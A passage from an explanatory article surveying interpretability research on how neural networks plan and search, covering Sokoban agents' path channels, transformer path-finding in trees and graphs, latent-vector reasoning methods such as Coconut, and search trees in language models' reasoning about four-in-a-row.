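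The researchers also tested 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra time. They edited the activations to mark the entrance square as one the agent would step onto. In the second layer, this edit was highly successful at making the agent push the first box aside and solve the level. The edit changed an earlier step by adding information about a later one, as look-ahead requires.

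### Channels that store moves and kernels that extend them

Probes can reveal a plan without revealing how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of another DRC agent with the same design. They found that many of the network's channels directly represent future moves. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box on that square will move right.

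The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold future moves of boxes, of the agent or of both. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others steps 10 to 50. To test the classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored earlier and let the network recompute those channels' values from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

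The network extends a route with kernels, small grids of weights that carry values from one square to its neighbours. The forward kernel for "right" copies a value one square to the right, where the box would be after the push, and the backward kernel for "right" copies it one square to the left. Turn kernels pass a value from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that continue in the same direction, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

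### One small grid, step by step

The following grid shows how the parts work together. It simplifies the network, and the strengths in the last step are invented. The agent can walk around the outside, but the box has to stay within the nine squares.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | | |
| B | | wall | wall |
| C | | | target |

1. Start: The network marks "down" and "right" at A1, where the box stands. It also marks "right" at C2, because a push from there would put the box on the target. A push down from B3 would do the same, but B3 is a wall and receives a negative value.
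2. Extend: Forward kernels copy "down" from A1 to B1 and "right" from A1 to A2. Meanwhile, a backward kernel copies "right" from C2 to C1.
3. Join: A box that moves down from B1 arrives at C1. A turn kernel links "down" at B1 to "right" at C1, and the two halves form one route: down, down, right, right.
4. Weaken: The other route reaches A3, where the box can move neither right nor down. A3 receives a negative value, which the backward kernel carries to A2 and then to A1.
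5. Choose: "Down" and "right" now compete at A1. Suppose that "down" has a strength of 1.2 and the dead end has reduced "right" to 0.4. If each loses half the strength of the other, "down" finishes at 1.0 and "right" at −0.2.

The network then turns the box's route into moves for the agent. It copies the pushes into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. It also extends a path from the agent to the square behind the box. Other channels extract the next move.

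### Dead ends and competing routes

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the network weakens dead ends on a 20 × 20 level. A route growing backward from the target passed a junction, continued straight, turned at one wall and stopped at another. Negative values then spread back along the route to the junction, and an alternative route grew from there until it met the route from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to continue it through the wall.

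They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

The network chooses between directions through a winner-takes-all mechanism. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so a small initial lead can grow until only one direction remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

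The long-term channels aren't part of this competition. If one box has to move right across a square now and another has to move down across it later, the network can store the second move without suppressing the first. Once the first box has moved, the second move passes into the short-term channels.

### Larger levels and stronger weights

The agent trained only on 10 × 10 grids, including the outer walls, but the same kernels can extend routes on larger grids. The network's output stage only works at the original size, so to test larger grids, the researchers replaced it with a simple probe that decodes the next move from the last layer.

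The agent then solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 × 15. It solved the level with the dead end at 20 × 20, but not at 30 × 30. On a 40 × 40 version, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the stored maps by 1.2, the agent solved the zigzag level up to 25 × 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 × 40.

The repair supports the paper's account because it follows from the diagnosis that values weaken as kernels pass them along. The repair also has limits. With a factor of 1.4, a plan on a 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

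### How closely this matches beam search

The Sokoban network meets the separation test because it can represent two routes for the same box at once, and an experimenter can close one while leaving the other in place.

The network binds the steps of a route together only in a limited way. It stores the steps of all routes on shared maps and links them by position, whereas a written list would keep each route's steps together. "Right" at C1 follows "down" at B1 because a box pushed down from B1 lands on C1. A change at one end of a route can therefore spread along it, but two routes that use the same push on the same square share its stored value.

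The network scores routes by their strength and chooses the strongest. However, strength doesn't measure how good a route is in the way the training reward does. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes, of 13 and 7 squares in total, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its straight final stretch arrived with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner.

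This network provides the strongest evidence of pruning so far. Routes fade because of negative values or stronger alternatives, and persist if an experimenter removes the cause. But the network chooses between them separately at each square instead of ranking whole routes. Unlike beam search, it can also return to a weakened alternative after a dead end, and it builds routes from both ends.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues use for an optimizer that arises through training. The case for an internal search is strong. Whether the network also represents an objective explicitly is more debatable, because the strengths that decide between routes partly reflect which route connects first. The account also doesn't explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan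 for no apparent reason.

The researchers found the same main structures in four more DRC agents that they trained separately, so the mechanism is not peculiar to one training run. But all of these agents play Sokoban, and the mechanism depends on the game's geometry. The channels stand for four directions, the kernels move values between neighbouring squares, and the boxes and targets are the ends of each route. Bush and colleagues describe the result as a domain-specific planning algorithm. They also report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC agent trained separately on a simplified Pac-Man game. The same design may therefore be able to learn planning in several games, but this does not show that a mechanism learned in Sokoban would work in another game.

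## Transformers trained to find paths in trees and graphs

The Sokoban network extends its plans across a grid, where each square has the same neighbours in every level. In a path-finding puzzle, the transformer instead reads a list of links between numbered points, called nodes, and the links change from puzzle to puzzle. Researchers generate these puzzles themselves, so they know every correct path and dead end and can train small transformers on as many examples as they like.

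### Climbing from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a model trained to find paths in trees, where every node except the root has exactly one parent. Each tree has 16 nodes with at most two children each. The model reads the 15 links in shuffled order, then the goal and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children.

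The transformer has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, so memorising answers can't explain this result.

At each fork on the way down, the model has to determine which child leads to the goal. The path up from the goal has no forks, because each node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same kind of task, points out that finding the path down requires finding the path up first.

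The trained model does climb upwards, a method known as backward chaining. Take a small tree with root 1, goal 7 and the links 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6 and 4→7. At the root, the model has to choose between 2 and 3:

| Layer | What the attention head does | Node it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position, and the goal to the last position | 7 |
| 2 | Finds the link that ends in 7 and copies its parent | 4 |
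| 3 | Finds the link that ends in 4 and copies its parent | 2 |
| 4 | Finds the link that ends in 2 and copies its parent | 1 |

The chain reaches the root through 2, so the model writes 2. The model then repeats the process with 2 as the current node, which leaves one fewer link to climb. Backward chaining never visits 3, 5 or 6. It looks ahead along a single path and doesn't need to compare alternatives, because a tree has only one path from the root to the goal.

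Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching that, unlike the ordinary form, identifies the information the heads carry. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two links above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work equally well. When they swapped the outputs of each head in this way, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links, one for each layer after the first.

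### Paths longer than the network is deep

When a path has more than five links, the model builds several pieces of it in parallel and joins them later, a process called path merging. It stores the pieces at the positions of tokens that no longer have another use, such as commas.

Suppose the path runs from root 1 through 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 to goal 8. In layers 2 to 4, the last position climbs from 8 to 7, 6 and 5. During the same layers, the position of a comma starts from 5 and collects 4, 3 and 2. In layer 5, the last position can match the end of its chain to the start of the comma's chain and copy that whole chain. This gives the model its next step, 2, although the goal is seven links from the root.

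The commas come before the goal in the text, so the model starts these pieces without any information about the goal, and many of them are bound to be useless for the path to it. The node a piece starts from depends mostly on the piece's position in the text. At one position, for example, the piece usually started from node 6, unless that node was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list.

A probe could read the pieces from the activations after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions with those from another tree, the model still found paths of up to four links as well as before. It did slightly worse on paths of five links and considerably worse on longer ones. The model therefore relies on the pieces mainly for longer paths. Like beam search, this method extends several partial sequences at once, but it doesn't have to rank them.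 A piece helps if it connects to the chain from the goal, and otherwise the model can ignore it.

The model also has a heuristic for cases where chaining and merging fail. Its last two layers raise the logits of any children of the current node that themselves have children. In the small tree, this rule would favour 4 over 5 as the step after 2, without any information about where 4 leads. When the goal is more than one link away, the next node can't be a leaf, so the rule excludes only wrong answers. It works especially well on long paths, because a long path in a tree of 16 nodes leaves few nodes for side branches. As in Leela, look-ahead and a heuristic both contribute to the output.

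The researchers analysed only inputs that list the links from the leaves up to the root, although they trained the model on shuffled lists. They also gave each node separate tokens for its roles as parent and child, which makes links easier to match than in ordinary text. They caution that large language models may solve such tasks differently.

### Graphs with more than one way to the goal

In a directed graph, a node can have several parents, so a search backward from the goal can also branch. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a directed graph without cycles, a start node and a goal node. The model had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal in a single forward pass.

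The model's performance depended heavily on the graphs used for training. In graphs with randomly drawn links, the model usually needs to search only one or two steps ahead to find the right direction. A model trained on such graphs did badly on problems that needed a longer search, including some of a length that had occurred in its training. The researchers therefore designed a training set in which all search lengths were equally common and simple rules did not help. After 883 million of these examples, a six-layer model was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. Another model, trained only on searches of up to 12 steps, also managed 13 and 14 steps but no more.

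The successful models use a more powerful version of path merging. At each node's position, the model stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer can combine the sets of two nodes, so the distance covered can double with each layer. On a line of links from node 1 to node 9, node 1's set begins with only node 2. The first merging layer adds the set stored at 2, which extends node 1's set to node 3. The second adds the set stored at 3, which has also grown, and extends node 1's set to node 5. The third extends it to node 9, eight links away.

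To find this algorithm, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time on 2,000 graphs, noted which ones affected the answer, and tested what information each of these depended on. Path merging accounted for almost all of the examples in the trained models, while the method did not find it in a network with random weights. Many of the merges combined smaller sets than they could have, so the reach did not double at every layer. Training did not require larger merges, because the model had more layers than its longest problems needed. The researchers believe this is why the model trained on 12 steps failed beyond 14.

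Path merging is search in a limited sense. The model follows every path, without pruning any, and chooses between them by whether they reach the goal. Its score has only two values, since a set either contains the goal or doesn't. A set records which nodes lie ahead but not the routes to them. If one route from 1 to 9 runs through 4 and another through 6, the set at node 1 contains 4, 6 and 9, but not the two routes. The model can cover so much of the graph because, unlike beam search, it doesn't keep a separate candidate for each route.

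### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer transformers of fixed width for each maximum graph size, starting each from different random weights. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum size increased. They then fixed the maximum at 31 nodes and varied the size of the model. Larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to solve the task. Letting a model write intermediate steps made the task easier to learn but did not remove the difficulty with large graphs.

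The paper concludes that scale alone is unlikely to give transformers a robust ability to search. The evidence is limited to small models trained only on these puzzles, and the paper acknowledges that much larger models might behave differently. It also suggests changes that might help, such as moving from easy to hard examples during training or using the same layers repeatedly.

In another experiment, the links were written as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the goal was a statement to prove. Models trained on this version learned in much the same way and had the same difficulty with larger puzzles, which shows that the graph format does not cause the difficulty. Because each model trained from scratch on its own version, the results don't show whether a model that learns to search in one format can do so in the other.

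*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also found that whether a transformer learns a general method depends on its training data. A simplified one-layer transformer could learn an algorithmic solution when no two connected nodes in the training graphs were more than three steps apart and the links were neither too sparse nor too dense. Both papers suggest that a network able to represent a search may still learn a shortcut instead, if the shortcut works on its training examples.

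### How far each extra layer can see

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove one result about what a transformer could compute and another about what training can find, and they provide a machine-checked version of the proofs. Their models perform depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back to try another. The models write each move as a token, including the moves back.

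Their result on depth concerns how far the model can check ahead before each move. For any number of layers k from three upwards, they construct a transformer with a look-ahead of

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. For k = 5, the layers do the following:

1. The first layer records both ends of each link.
2. The second gathers the direct neighbours of each node, which gives a reach of one step.
3. The third and fourth each double the reach, to two steps and then four.
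4. The fifth checks whether any unvisited neighbour of the current node has the goal within reach.

The move to the neighbour adds one more step, so the total lookahead is five steps. It would be nine steps with six layers and 129 with ten.

The doubling resembles the path merging that Saparov's team found in trained models. The construction relies on unmasked attention, in which every position can attend to the whole input, whereas models that write ordinary text can attend only to earlier positions. As in path merging, the check determines only whether a neighbour can reach the goal within range. If two neighbours can, the model takes the one with the lower number, even if the other is closer. If no neighbour can, it falls back on ordinary depth-first search.

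The proof about learning covers much less. It applies to a two-layer model, which has no look-ahead of this kind. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and train only the weights that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. Every training example is the same small graph with its nodes renumbered, and the training gives equal weight to every possible numbering. The weights must also start from small values in a particular pattern.

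Under these conditions, the model learns a rule that works on every graph with the same number of nodes, N. One head learns to favour neighbours that the search has not yet visited, and the other favours the node the search came from. The preference for unvisited neighbours grows twice as fast, so the model goes back only when there are none left. After training time t, the remaining error is at most proportional to t^(−(N−1)/N). In a test with 16 nodes, the trained rule eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 situations taken from 300 random graphs.

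These results are compatible with the failures in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, where the model had to work out the direction in one pass and learn its own method from general training examples. The proof assumes half of the mechanism is already in place and covers a rule that uses no information beyond the next node. Nobody has yet proved that training would find the weights for the five-step check.

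### The correct path that the model does not take

Graphs with two equally good paths can be used to look for candidates that a model does not use. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained language models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model on such graphs. Each graph has two correct paths from node 1 to node 2, which share no other nodes. It also has one or two decoys, which start at node 1 and are as long as the correct paths but end elsewhere. Short paths have four nodes, counting both ends, and long ones have six. The researchers then examined how much information the model's activations on the prompt contain about the correct path that the model did not write.

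They measured this with mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values of X and Y. Suppose X is one of two equally common activation patterns and Y is one of two equally common paths. If each pattern always occurs with its own path, knowing X determines Y, and the mutual information is one bit. If each pattern occurs with its own path three quarters of the time, the mutual information is 0.19 bits. If this happens only half the time, as it would by chance, the mutual information is zero.

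The formula requires counting how often each pair occurs, but raw activations almost never repeat exactly. A prompt with a short path produces about 590,000 numbers on average. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to reduce them to one of 256 codes. This network turns the activations into a short vector and replaces it with the nearest of 256 stored vectors, whose index is the code. It then approximately reconstructs the original activations from the stored vector.

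This loses a lot of detail. For short paths, the average reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the activations. However, when the researchers tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information, it ranked the cases correctly. They therefore use the figures only to compare cases within one experiment.

### How far ahead the prompt's code reaches

Before examining the unused path, the researchers measured how much information the prompt's code contains about later steps of the model's output. For comparison, they trained models on sentences from an artificial grammar, where mostly local rules determine the next token. The model read the first 8 to 24 tokens of a sentence and continued it. The code for the opening shared the most information with the activations that produced the next token. By the tenth token after that, the amount of shared information had fallen to about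 a fifth. A model with over 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline.

In path-finding, the prompt's code still contained a lot of information about later nodes. With short paths, it contained more about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

The construction of the graphs offers a simpler explanation for that detail. The goal has exactly two neighbours, one on each correct path, because no distracting branches start from it. The start has four neighbours on the main paths alone, two of which lead to decoys. A model can therefore find both possible second nodes by looking up the two links that contain the goal. Finding the first node takes one more step. The higher figure shows that the model processes information about later nodes early, but a single lookup could account for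 it.

### Information about the unused path

For puzzles that the model solved, the researchers divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about a decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean that the prompt's code contains no more information about the unused path than about the decoy. They compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, in which extra output heads also learn to predict the token after the next.

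| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret as branch awareness. In both columns, the more accurate model also has the higher ratio. The researchers take this as a sign that better models keep more information about other branches, but comparing two models per task can't establish that.

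The researchers measured short and long paths differently, which could partly explain the drop from 7.60 to 1.45. For short paths, they gave each whole path a single code. For long ones, they measured the information about each intermediate node separately and took the average. They also left out many of the layers when they compressed the activations for long paths. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the models lose track of alternatives as paths grow.

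The ratios also don't show how much information is involved. A ratio of 7.6 could come from dividing 0.76 bits by 0.1 or 0.0076 bits by 0.001. The first would suggest that the activations contain a lot of information about the unused path, and the second that they contain almost none about either path.

### Marking nodes without comparing paths

The prompt lists the links of both correct paths and of the decoys, so the activations must contain information about all of them. Comparing the unused path with a decoy partly controls for this, because a model that only copied the prompt into its activations should carry about as much information about one as about the other, giving a ratio close to 1. The high ratios for short paths therefore suggest that the model has begun to distinguish relevant nodes from irrelevant ones.

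The model could do so without representing either path as a candidate. Suppose the correct paths are 1–7–9–2 and 1–4–6–2, and the decoy is 1–5–8–3. Working backwards from the goal, the model marks 9 and 6, then 7 and 4, but never 5, 8 or 3. The ratio would be well above 1, because the model marks the whole of the unused path and none of the decoy. But it holds only one set of useful nodes and doesn't record that 7 belongs with 9 and 4 with 6.

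The training gives the model little reason to compare the two paths, because they have the same length and either counts as correct. If the training examples use both equally often, the best prediction after node 1 gives 7 and 4 a probability of 50% each. A model has to identify both nodes to predict well, and it can start doing so while it reads the prompt. A model that predicts the next token well would therefore have some information about the unused path even if it never compares the paths.

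And because mutual information measures only association, the activations might carry traces of the second path that never affect the output.

### What a causal test would need

An experimenter could begin by disrupting one path inside the network. In the example, they could run the model on the full graph, then on the graph without the link between 9 and 2. Patching the second run's activations for this link into the first run should make 7 less likely as the next step and leave 4 as the model's choice. Patching a link in the decoy the same way should change nothing. These results would show that the model depends on the two paths separately, but a model that only marks useful nodes could produce them too, since 7 would lose its mark along with 9.

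To test whether a model compares two paths, the puzzles would need a number on each link, with the better path being the one with the lower total. Some examples would need the better path to have more links. If the better path were always the shorter one, the model could find it without a comparison, because marks that spread backwards from the goal reach the start sooner along the shorter path. The model could take whichever path connects first, much as the Sokoban network does. If a model learned to choose the path with the lower total, researchers could look for both totals in its activations. They could then raise the lower total above the other without changing any links. The model should switch paths if it compares the totals, but not if it follows marks.

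## Search spread over several generated steps

The number of layers limits how far a transformer can search for a path in one forward pass. A model gains more steps by feeding its output back in as input. A 12-layer model that does this six times makes seven passes and runs 84 layers in sequence. Every pass uses the same weights, as in the Sokoban network. The model can feed back either text or lists of numbers (vectors) taken from its activations.

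### Feeding back vectors instead of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. After each pass, the model uses the activations after its last layer as the next input instead of choosing a token. After a fixed number of these passes, it returns to text and writes its answer.

Training starts from written solutions. At each later stage, the researchers replace one more of the solution's opening steps with one or two vectors and train the model only on the text that remains. They tested GPT-2, a small language model, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed. A ProsQA puzzle lists facts such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to, so the model has to find a path through a graph.

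| Method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answer only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Staged training with filler tokens instead of vectors | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Staged training with neither | 95.5% | 21.6% |

The filler tokens give the model extra positions for computation, but they don't carry results from one pass to the next. On ProsQA they work almost as well as the vectors, so nearly all of Coconut's advantage there comes from the staged training. On GSM8K, accuracy is 10 percentage points higher with the vectors than with the filler tokens.

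Hao and colleagues suggest that Coconut performs something like breadth-first search, which explores every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. To look for this, they made the model switch to text after one or two vectors and recorded the probability of each concept it might write next. In one puzzle, the start had four neighbours. After one vector, the most probable concept was the neighbour "lempus", at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which follows from a different neighbour, "grimpus". Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first vector than after the second.

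The example shows that the model had not committed to "lempus", but next-token probabilities alone don't establish that it extended "lempus" and "grimpus" in parallel.

### One vector for every node reached

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how a single vector could support such a search. Their task gives the model a directed graph, a start node and two possible destinations, exactly one of which the start can reach. Each node v has its own direction u(v) in the model's activations, at right angles to all the others. They construct a transformer whose vector after c passes is

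t(c) = (1/√|V|) × Σ u(v)

where V is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V| is the number of nodes in it, and the sum runs over all of them. The researchers call this sum a superposition.

They prove that two layers are enough. For any limit on the number of nodes and the length of the input, one fixed set of weights solves every graph within those limits if the model produces at least D vectors, where D is the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes.

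In the best known result, fixed-depth transformers that reason in text take on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 5, that is about 10,000 tokens, compared with 5 vectors. Nobody has proved that text needs that many tokens, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the advantage of vectors is.

Take a graph with four nodes and the links 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→4, with node 1 as the start. The first layer copies both ends of each link to one position, and the search then runs as follows:

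1. The first vector is the direction for node 1 alone.
2. In the second layer, the vector attends to every link that begins at a node it contains. These are 1→2 and 1→3, so the model adds nodes 2 and 3. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 now have a weight of 1/√3 each, or about 0.58.
3. In the next pass, the vector attends to all four links and adds node 4. Two links lead there, so node 4 receives a double contribution, but the last part of the layer sets every weight above a small threshold to the same value. Each of the four nodes ends with a weight of 0.5.
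4. To answer, the model compares the weights of the two destinations. If they are node 4 and a node in an unconnected part of the graph, the weights are 0.5 and 0, and the model picks node 4.

A model reasoning in text would have to name node 2 or node 3 after the first step. Both lead to node 4 here, but if one were a dead end, the model might have to go back.

A beam with a width of one would drop either node 2 or node 3, depending on their scores, whereas the vector keeps every node and gives each the same weight. It has no scores until the final comparison, and its threshold removes noise, not weak candidates. Like the sets in path merging, the vector doesn't record routes, such as whether the search reached node 4 through node 2 or node 3. It passes the separation test, since subtracting the direction for node 2 leaves node 3 in place, but it fails the binding test. Holding so many nodes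 requires a wide network, because the number of dimensions in the construction grows in proportion to the vocabulary.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps. It answered nearly all of them correctly, while a 12-layer model that reasoned in text got 83% right. The two-layer model's vectors were less even than those in the construction. When it produced the second vector, its attention scores averaged 0.03 for links from nodes it had not yet reached, 0.71 for links from nodes it had reached, and 1.72 for links on the route to the answer.

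The preference for the right route looks like a form of scoring. The researchers trained another model to predict random nodes at the right distance, and it developed a similar preference, so the preference may not simply reflect the written solutions used to train the first model, which always follow the right route. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, offers a reason why training preserves several candidates. It shows that, in a simplified two-layer model, the strength with which the model follows links from its current nodes stays bounded during training, which stops it from committing too heavily to one of them.

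### Whether trained models use the vectors this way

Most language models learn to predict text before being trained to reason with vectors, and Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that this makes a large difference. When they removed the vectors from Coconut models built on four pretrained language models, accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them. The correct answer was already the leading candidate at the first reasoning step, so the model seems to find it in one pass and then copy it forward.

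Models that the researchers trained from scratch did depend on their vectors. The correct next node usually had the highest probability at each step, but competing nodes also had substantial probability. Removing the vectors lowered a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so the removal probably disrupts more than the search itself.

Width mattered more than depth, as the construction would suggest. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72.4%. The deeper model still reached 70.0% without its vectors.

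Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, which requires no extra training. It feeds back a mixture of the input vectors for the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the mixture with its most probable token barely changed the later activations, partly because a single token usually dominated the mixture. When the researchers gave several tokens equal weight in another pretrained model, its last layers still settled on few candidates, a tendency that grew during pretraining. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that the basic version of Soft Thinking generally does worse than written reasoning.

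Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added strong random noise to the last vector before the answer in a Coconut model built on Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy stayed at 99.4% on ProsQA but fell from 37.0% to 20.6% on GSM8K. The model therefore used the vector for some GSM8K problems and answered others without it.

To test whether the vectors hold several candidates, Cui and colleagues had an improved GPT-2 version of Coconut generate one to five steps as vectors and then sampled the rest of the solution 100 times. They compared this with a model that wrote the same number of steps as text before sampling began.

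| Steps before sampling | Different answers, vectors | Different answers, text | Correct by majority vote, vectors | Correct by majority vote, text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 39.4% | 43.6% |

With vectors, more answers remain possible and the correct one appears more often among the 100 samples, but the model doesn't favour it enough for it to win more majority votes. Cui and colleagues attribute the falling number of answers to implicit pruning, since a full breadth-first search should accumulate candidates. A simpler explanation is that fewer steps remain to sample after five vectors than after one, which leaves less room for variation. The number also falls when the steps are text. The pruning test requires changing a candidate's score, which the experiment didn't do.

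Different training may produce different results. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) describes a method that shortens reasoning on mathematics problems by a factor of 2.7 to 5.5 and reports that its vectors combine several chains of reasoning. But *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which training Coconut on additional valid solutions to the same problem brought no improvement. So far, the best evidence for a search in vectors comes from small models trained from scratch on graph puzzles.

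### Choosing the next node from a written record

A model that reasons in text can write down what it has tried and read it later, so it doesn't have to hold the whole search in its activations. It still has to decide where to go next. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) isolated this decision in *Transformers in the Dark*. In their task, the model explores a hidden tree with rewards at some of its leaves. Each time it visits a node, the environment reveals the node's children and a noisy estimate of the reward below that node. The model then reads the record so far and chooses an unvisited node to visit next.

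The researchers proved that transformers can carry out several standard strategies exactly, although their proofs assume a simplified form of attention. Three layers are enough for greedy leaf sampling, which always picks an unvisited node whose parent has the highest estimate:

1. The first layer marks which nodes in the record the model has visited and which it has only seen as children.
2. The second finds the unvisited nodes and gives each its parent's estimate.
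3. The third selects the node with the highest estimate.

The researchers needed 12 layers for strategies that walk down from the root at every step, such as UCT, a rule from Monte Carlo tree search that balances promising branches against little-explored ones. Beam search was not among the strategies. Like beam search, greedy leaf sampling ranks candidates by score, but it never discards them, so it can return to a weak one later.

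Kim and colleagues then trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on records of each strategy. The transformers found rewards about as well as the original strategies and handled somewhat longer searches and deeper trees than those in training. For strategies that pick directly among unvisited nodes, the transformers' choices closely matched the original probabilities. The match was weaker for strategies that walk down the tree, partly because the training records left out the walk, so the model had to compute its result in one step.

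Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this skill reliably. Qwen3-8B, a general language model, did no better on the hidden trees than picking unvisited nodes at random, and it did worse with its reasoning mode switched on. In a separate task, finding a target paper among academic articles, further training on search records raised its success rate from 26% to 50%. Letting an external UCT program choose the next node raised it to 55%. In the hidden-tree experiments, the environment supplied both the candidates and their scores, so the results show that a transformer can learn to select among candidates but not that it can generate or evaluate them.

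Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model to do all three. They first taught it the rules and the value of positions in chess, Fischer Random Chess (which shuffles the starting pieces), Connect Four and Hex. In internal search, the model writes out a tree of possible continuations as text, followed by its chosen move. In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and uses the model to guide it. Both methods improved the model's results against strong game programs. In chess, it reached grandmaster level while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster. Writing out a tree can help a model play better, but we can't tell from this which parts of the tree the model uses.

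### Search trees that models write without being taught to

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in general language models playing four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board. After a tournament among 27 models, the researchers analysed 9,696 passages of reasoning from the 14 models whose full reasoning text they could read.

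GPT-5 converted each passage into a tree, with the model's possible first moves at the top, the replies it considered below them, and so on. The researchers checked 140 of these trees against versions made by hand. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of cases and the entire tree right in 75.0%. Half of the imperfect trees differed from the handmade versions by about one node.

Models that wrote larger trees tended to win more games. The advantage came from considering more first moves, and depth made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves. The longest line in a model's tree averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. An earlier study estimated 4 to 6 moves for people, but it inferred this from their play, so the comparison is rough.

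To find out how the trees affect moves, Chen and colleagues compared rules for choosing a first move. All the rules score positions with the same kind of formula, which counts patterns such as three in a row for each side. The myopic rule scores the board immediately after each first move. The full-tree rule scores the end of every written line and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move for itself. The rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

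| First move | Score after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| X | 3 | −4 |
| Y | 2 | 1 |

The myopic rule prefers X, while the full-tree rule prefers Y. The myopic rule predicted the actual moves better for all 13 models with enough data. When the rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512.

A third rule mixes the two:

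value = (1 − γ) × score after the move + γ × value from deeper in the tree

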